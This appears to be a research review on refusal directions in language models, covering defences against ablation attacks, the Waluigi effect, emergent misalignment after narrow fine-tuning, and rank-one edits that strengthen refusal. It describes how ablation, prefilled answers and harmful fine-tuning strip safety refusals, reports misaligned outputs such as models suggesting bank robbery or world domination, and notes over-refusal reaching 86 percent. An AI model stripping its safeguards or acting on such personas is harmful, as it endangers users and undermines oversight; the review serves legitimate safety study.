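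In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) tried to hide the refusal direction by replacing the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes and correcting the later layers that use them. This raised refusals after ablation by only 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B. It raised them by 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B, but reduced the model's usefulness more.

Brugere and colleagues retrained several of these defences on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. The table shows average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ablating the difference in means, after an attack that writes the opening of a compliant answer, and across five attacks including those two. The overall score also accounts for coherence, directness, wrongful refusals and general knowledge, and a higher score is better. The figures for refusal aliases cover only seven models.

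| Defence | Harm after ablation | Harm with opening supplied | Mean harm, five attacks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.339 | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| Reduced separability (INSEP) | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.126 | 0.200 | 0.162 | 0.378 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.436 | 0.003 | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 0.643 | 0.503 | 0.586 | 0.391 |

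Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harm when the attack supplied the opening of the model's answer, but barely helped against ablation. It also made some models refuse far too often, with wrongful refusals reaching 86 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Refusal aliases reduced harm partly by damaging the models, which often gave incoherent or evasive answers. Refusal feature adversarial training did worse than no defence, although it had succeeded in the original experiments.

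The comparison favours Brugere and colleagues' own method in some ways. They trained the other defences at their published default settings, which may not suit the models tested. When they tuned some of these defences, most improved, by up to 0.32 in overall score. The eight models did not include Llama-3-8B, for which Young reports the large improvement. The results still show that a defence can work well on one model and fail on another, and that training under ablation doesn't reliably produce refusals that survive it. Young also found that newer open models are not uniformly better than their predecessors at resisting refusal removal.

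The defences that worked against ablation did not protect against further training. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The undefended version then had a harm score of 0.727, the version with reduced separability scored 0.717, and the other defended versions scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Concentration in one direction therefore seems to affect how easily ablation removes refusal, but it made almost no difference to how easily fine-tuning removed it.

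## Whether a separable value can be reversed

A model that has stopped refusing is not yet a model that pursues harm, but the hypothesis predicts that safety training makes both outcomes easier to bring about. Removal and reversal differ geometrically. Take an activation $h = (3, 4)$ and a direction $\hat r = (1, 0)$. Ablation subtracts the component along $\hat r$ once, which gives (0, 4). Inversion subtracts it twice, which reflects the activation to the other side:

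$$h' = h - 2(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r = (3,4) - 6\,(1,0) = (-3,4)$$

If harmful prompts average (3, 4) and harmless ones average (−2, 4), ablation moves both averages to (0, 4). Reflection moves them to (−3, 4) and (2, 4), which are still 5 apart, so a probe with its sign flipped would work as well as before. Steering by a fixed (−6, 0) also moves the harmful average to (−3, 4), but it moves the harmless one to (−8, 4), far from the values for any ordinary prompt.

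Reversing the direction of steering may not produce an equal and opposite effect, because later layers may respond differently. Xu and colleagues steered two models on traits that included psychopathy and power-seeking, and measured how much more probability each model assigned to an answer with the trait than to one with its opposite. Weak steering generally changed this preference in proportion to its strength, but strengthening it further had less and less additional effect.

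Even a perfect inversion reverses only what the direction controls. Reversing the refusal direction makes the model comply, and reversing the harmfulness direction makes it misjudge what is harmful, as in Zhao and colleagues' bomb example, but neither makes it want to do harm. Reversing the model's values that way would require a direction that runs from helping people to hurting them, and nothing about the refusal or harmfulness directions shows that either is like that.

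### The Waluigi effect

One well-known argument implies that safety training makes a value easier to reverse, however the model represents it internally. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, claimed that training a language model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the nasty counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi. Nardo treats a chatbot as a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far, so training for politeness favours both polite characters and rude ones pretending to be polite.

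Nardo gives three reasons to expect this. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum that bans talk of pink elephants probably has users who talk about them. Stories with a hero usually also have a villain with the opposite traits. And most of the information needed to describe a character goes into specifying which traits matter, with very little needed for their signs (whether the character has each trait or its opposite). If picking out 20 traits takes 200 bits and each sign takes one more, describing the first character takes 220 bits, and describing its opposite then takes at most another 20.

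The argument about signs is the closest to the hypothesis, because a trait can be treated as a direction and its sign as the side on which the activation lies. But training makes the opposite trait easier to elicit only if training is what specified the trait. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023) objects that a pretrained model can already act kind or unkind on request, so training it to be kind shouldn't make unkindness much easier to elicit. It also questions whether traits have exact opposites. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and a chatbot that always answers "plant" has no obvious opposite.

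Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the waluigi, because a single rude line rules out a polite character, but a rude character can pretend to be polite. Commenters offered a counterexample in which the luigi always says A, the waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, and half of all conversations never contain a B, however long they last. Others replied that a model processes only a limited stretch of text at a time. With a window of ten lines, the probability of the waluigi can't fall below 1 in 1,025, so a B must eventually appear. Nardo then conceded that the collapse isn't inevitable. The expected wait for a B grows quickly with the size of the window, and would exceed $10^{30}$ lines with a window of 100 lines.

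Nardo argues that RLHF can't remove a waluigi that behaves perfectly while being tested, because it earns the same reward as a luigi. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that RLHF makes the model worse overall. For example, a model might start with 1,000 equally likely characters, of whom 500 are good, 10 are deceptive and 490 are openly bad. If training removes the openly bad ones, the deceptive share rises from 1 to 2 percent, but the share of all bad characters falls from 50 to 2 percent.

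Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. They model a language model's output as a weighted combination of components, each with its own preferences among outputs. If Luigi gains weight but the overall output must stay close to the original, something has to offset the gain. When only one component opposes Luigi, and leaving out a small error term, its weight must rise by at least

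$$\frac{\delta\,\|v_H\|^2 - \varepsilon\,\|v_H\|}{|\langle v_W, v_H\rangle|}$$

Here $\delta$ is Luigi's extra weight, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted change in output, and $v_H$ and $v_W$ describe which outputs Luigi and Waluigi favour. If $\delta$ is 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, $v_H$ has length 1 and the overlap between $v_H$ and $v_W$ is −0.5, Waluigi's weight rises by at least 0.12. If $\varepsilon$ is instead 0.1 or more, Waluigi's weight need not rise.

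This version of the theorem is flawed because it assumes that no component other than Waluigi loses weight. The weights must add up to 1, so any weight Luigi gains would have to come from Waluigi. The bound can hold if the weight comes from components unrelated to Luigi instead, but if it comes from components similar to Luigi, Waluigi may not need to grow. The theorem also requires the change to be small, whereas safety training is supposed to change answers to harmful requests a great deal. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that the components correspond to personas inside a real model.

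They also prove that, for the same small change in output, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than strengthening Luigi alone. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports experiments with a related effect, where eliciting a trait during training can suppress it afterwards. For example, training on capitalised Spanish answers could produce a model that wrote Spanish without the capitals, or one that wrote capitalised English. Neither result tests Nardo's main claim, which would require measuring how easily a model shows the opposite of a trait before and after training for that trait.

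### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied change that looks like a broad reversal is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* recounts that models trained this way sometimes wrote about dominating the world or chose Hitler as their ideal dinner guest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals. A model that no longer refuses gives harmful answers to harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model also gives them to innocent questions.

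*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions per field, fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

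According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study by Soligo and colleagues computed a direction for misalignment by taking the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

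A direction that controls misalignment may represent a persona rather than a safety direction with its sign reversed. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they selected the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplified them because they make those answers more likely.

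Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering along a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) comes closest to testing inversion. It examines the features in GPT-4o whose activity fell most during training on bad advice. Strengthening the feature that fell most, which is most active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model. Steering the original model against many of the features that best reduced misalignment had only a limited effect, whereas it should have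 made the model malicious if a good trait and its opposite were two ends of one direction. Steering against the assistant feature made answers creative, abstract and whimsical. The persona features, by contrast, could be used both to cause misalignment and to reduce it. The experiments used only one steering strength, so stronger steering might have had more effect.

Another test suggests that the honesty direction survives emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered its honesty score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model raised honesty to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, depending on the method, and cut misaligned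 answers to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. The test could have missed a moderate rotation, but if the direction had reversed, the vector should have made the model less honest.

Fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned may not give it a coherent harmful persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers near the top of the rating scale, while base models role-playing toxic personas did not.

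### How robust the effect is

Emergent misalignment is less widespread than early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across random seeds. It appeared late in training, after the models had learned the narrow task, so stopping training early could avoid it.

Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can also be undone quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on secure code for 35 small steps, which left 0.1 percent misalignment. The same amount of training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 percent. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

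The cause is still in dispute. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) discusses the possibility that models forget their alignment training, which would make the change a relapse rather than a reversal. One piece of evidence is that fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause some misalignment, though much less. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that training a model to stop refusing in one domain can also cause broad misalignment, even though losing refusals and turning malicious are different outcomes.

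### Does safety training make reversal easier?

No experiment seems to have tested whether a base model or its aligned version is easier to reverse. In a related study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations from both the pretrained and the instruct model, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned particular answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the model's earlier state matters, but not that safety training makes it more vulnerable.

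The closest comparison is between safety-trained models and "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI trained to answer requests without the usual safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of GPT-4o on the same incorrect answers, and both became highly and similarly misaligned. When they used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

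Both results count against the prediction that safety training makes reversal easier. They also weaken the forgetting explanation, because these models had no safety training to forget. However, a helpful-only model has had more training than a base model. OpenAI had rewarded the GPT-4o version for answering every request, and it already scored 7 percent on the misalignment test, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked for help with ordinary problems. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused some requests. A better test would be to give two copies of one base model the same instruction training, adding safety data for only one, and then fine-tune both on the same bad advice.

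### Strengthening refusal with the same direction

If refusal depends on one direction, a developer can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) made a small, permanent rank-one change to models' weight matrices that increased the matrices' output along the refusal direction. The table shows results for some ordinary aligned models and for all four Dolphin models, which their developer had fine-tuned to ignore safety rules.

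| Model | Refuses harmful requests, before → after | Answers harmless requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Dolphin, Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% → 46.0% | 100% → 99.4% |
| Dolphin, Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0% → 86.0% | 100% → 99.6% |
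| Dolphin, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Dolphin, Mistral 24B | 64.4% → 92.0% | 100% → 100% |

The edit also made jailbreaks less effective. On one collection, their success rate against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90.7 to 36.7 percent. Wrongful refusals rose only slightly, except in the smallest models, but they were measured on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which are an easier test than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

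One direction can therefore both weaken and strengthen refusal, so control over refusal is roughly symmetric. But at the extremes the model answers everything or refuses everything, so this symmetry doesn't show that anyone can turn a harmless model into a malicious one.

Restoring refusal was also harder than strengthening it. The Dolphin models refused too little to provide a clear direction, so Abu Shairah and colleagues measured it while instructing the models to reject harmful requests. They removed the instruction for the tests. When they measured the direction without the instruction, the edit reduced refusals in three of the four models. They conclude that uncensored models keep a latent safety direction, but the instruction may instead have prompted a general ability to decline requests.

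Like a wider gap between harmful and harmless prompts, a stronger refusal direction should help against hostile prompts but not against ablation.
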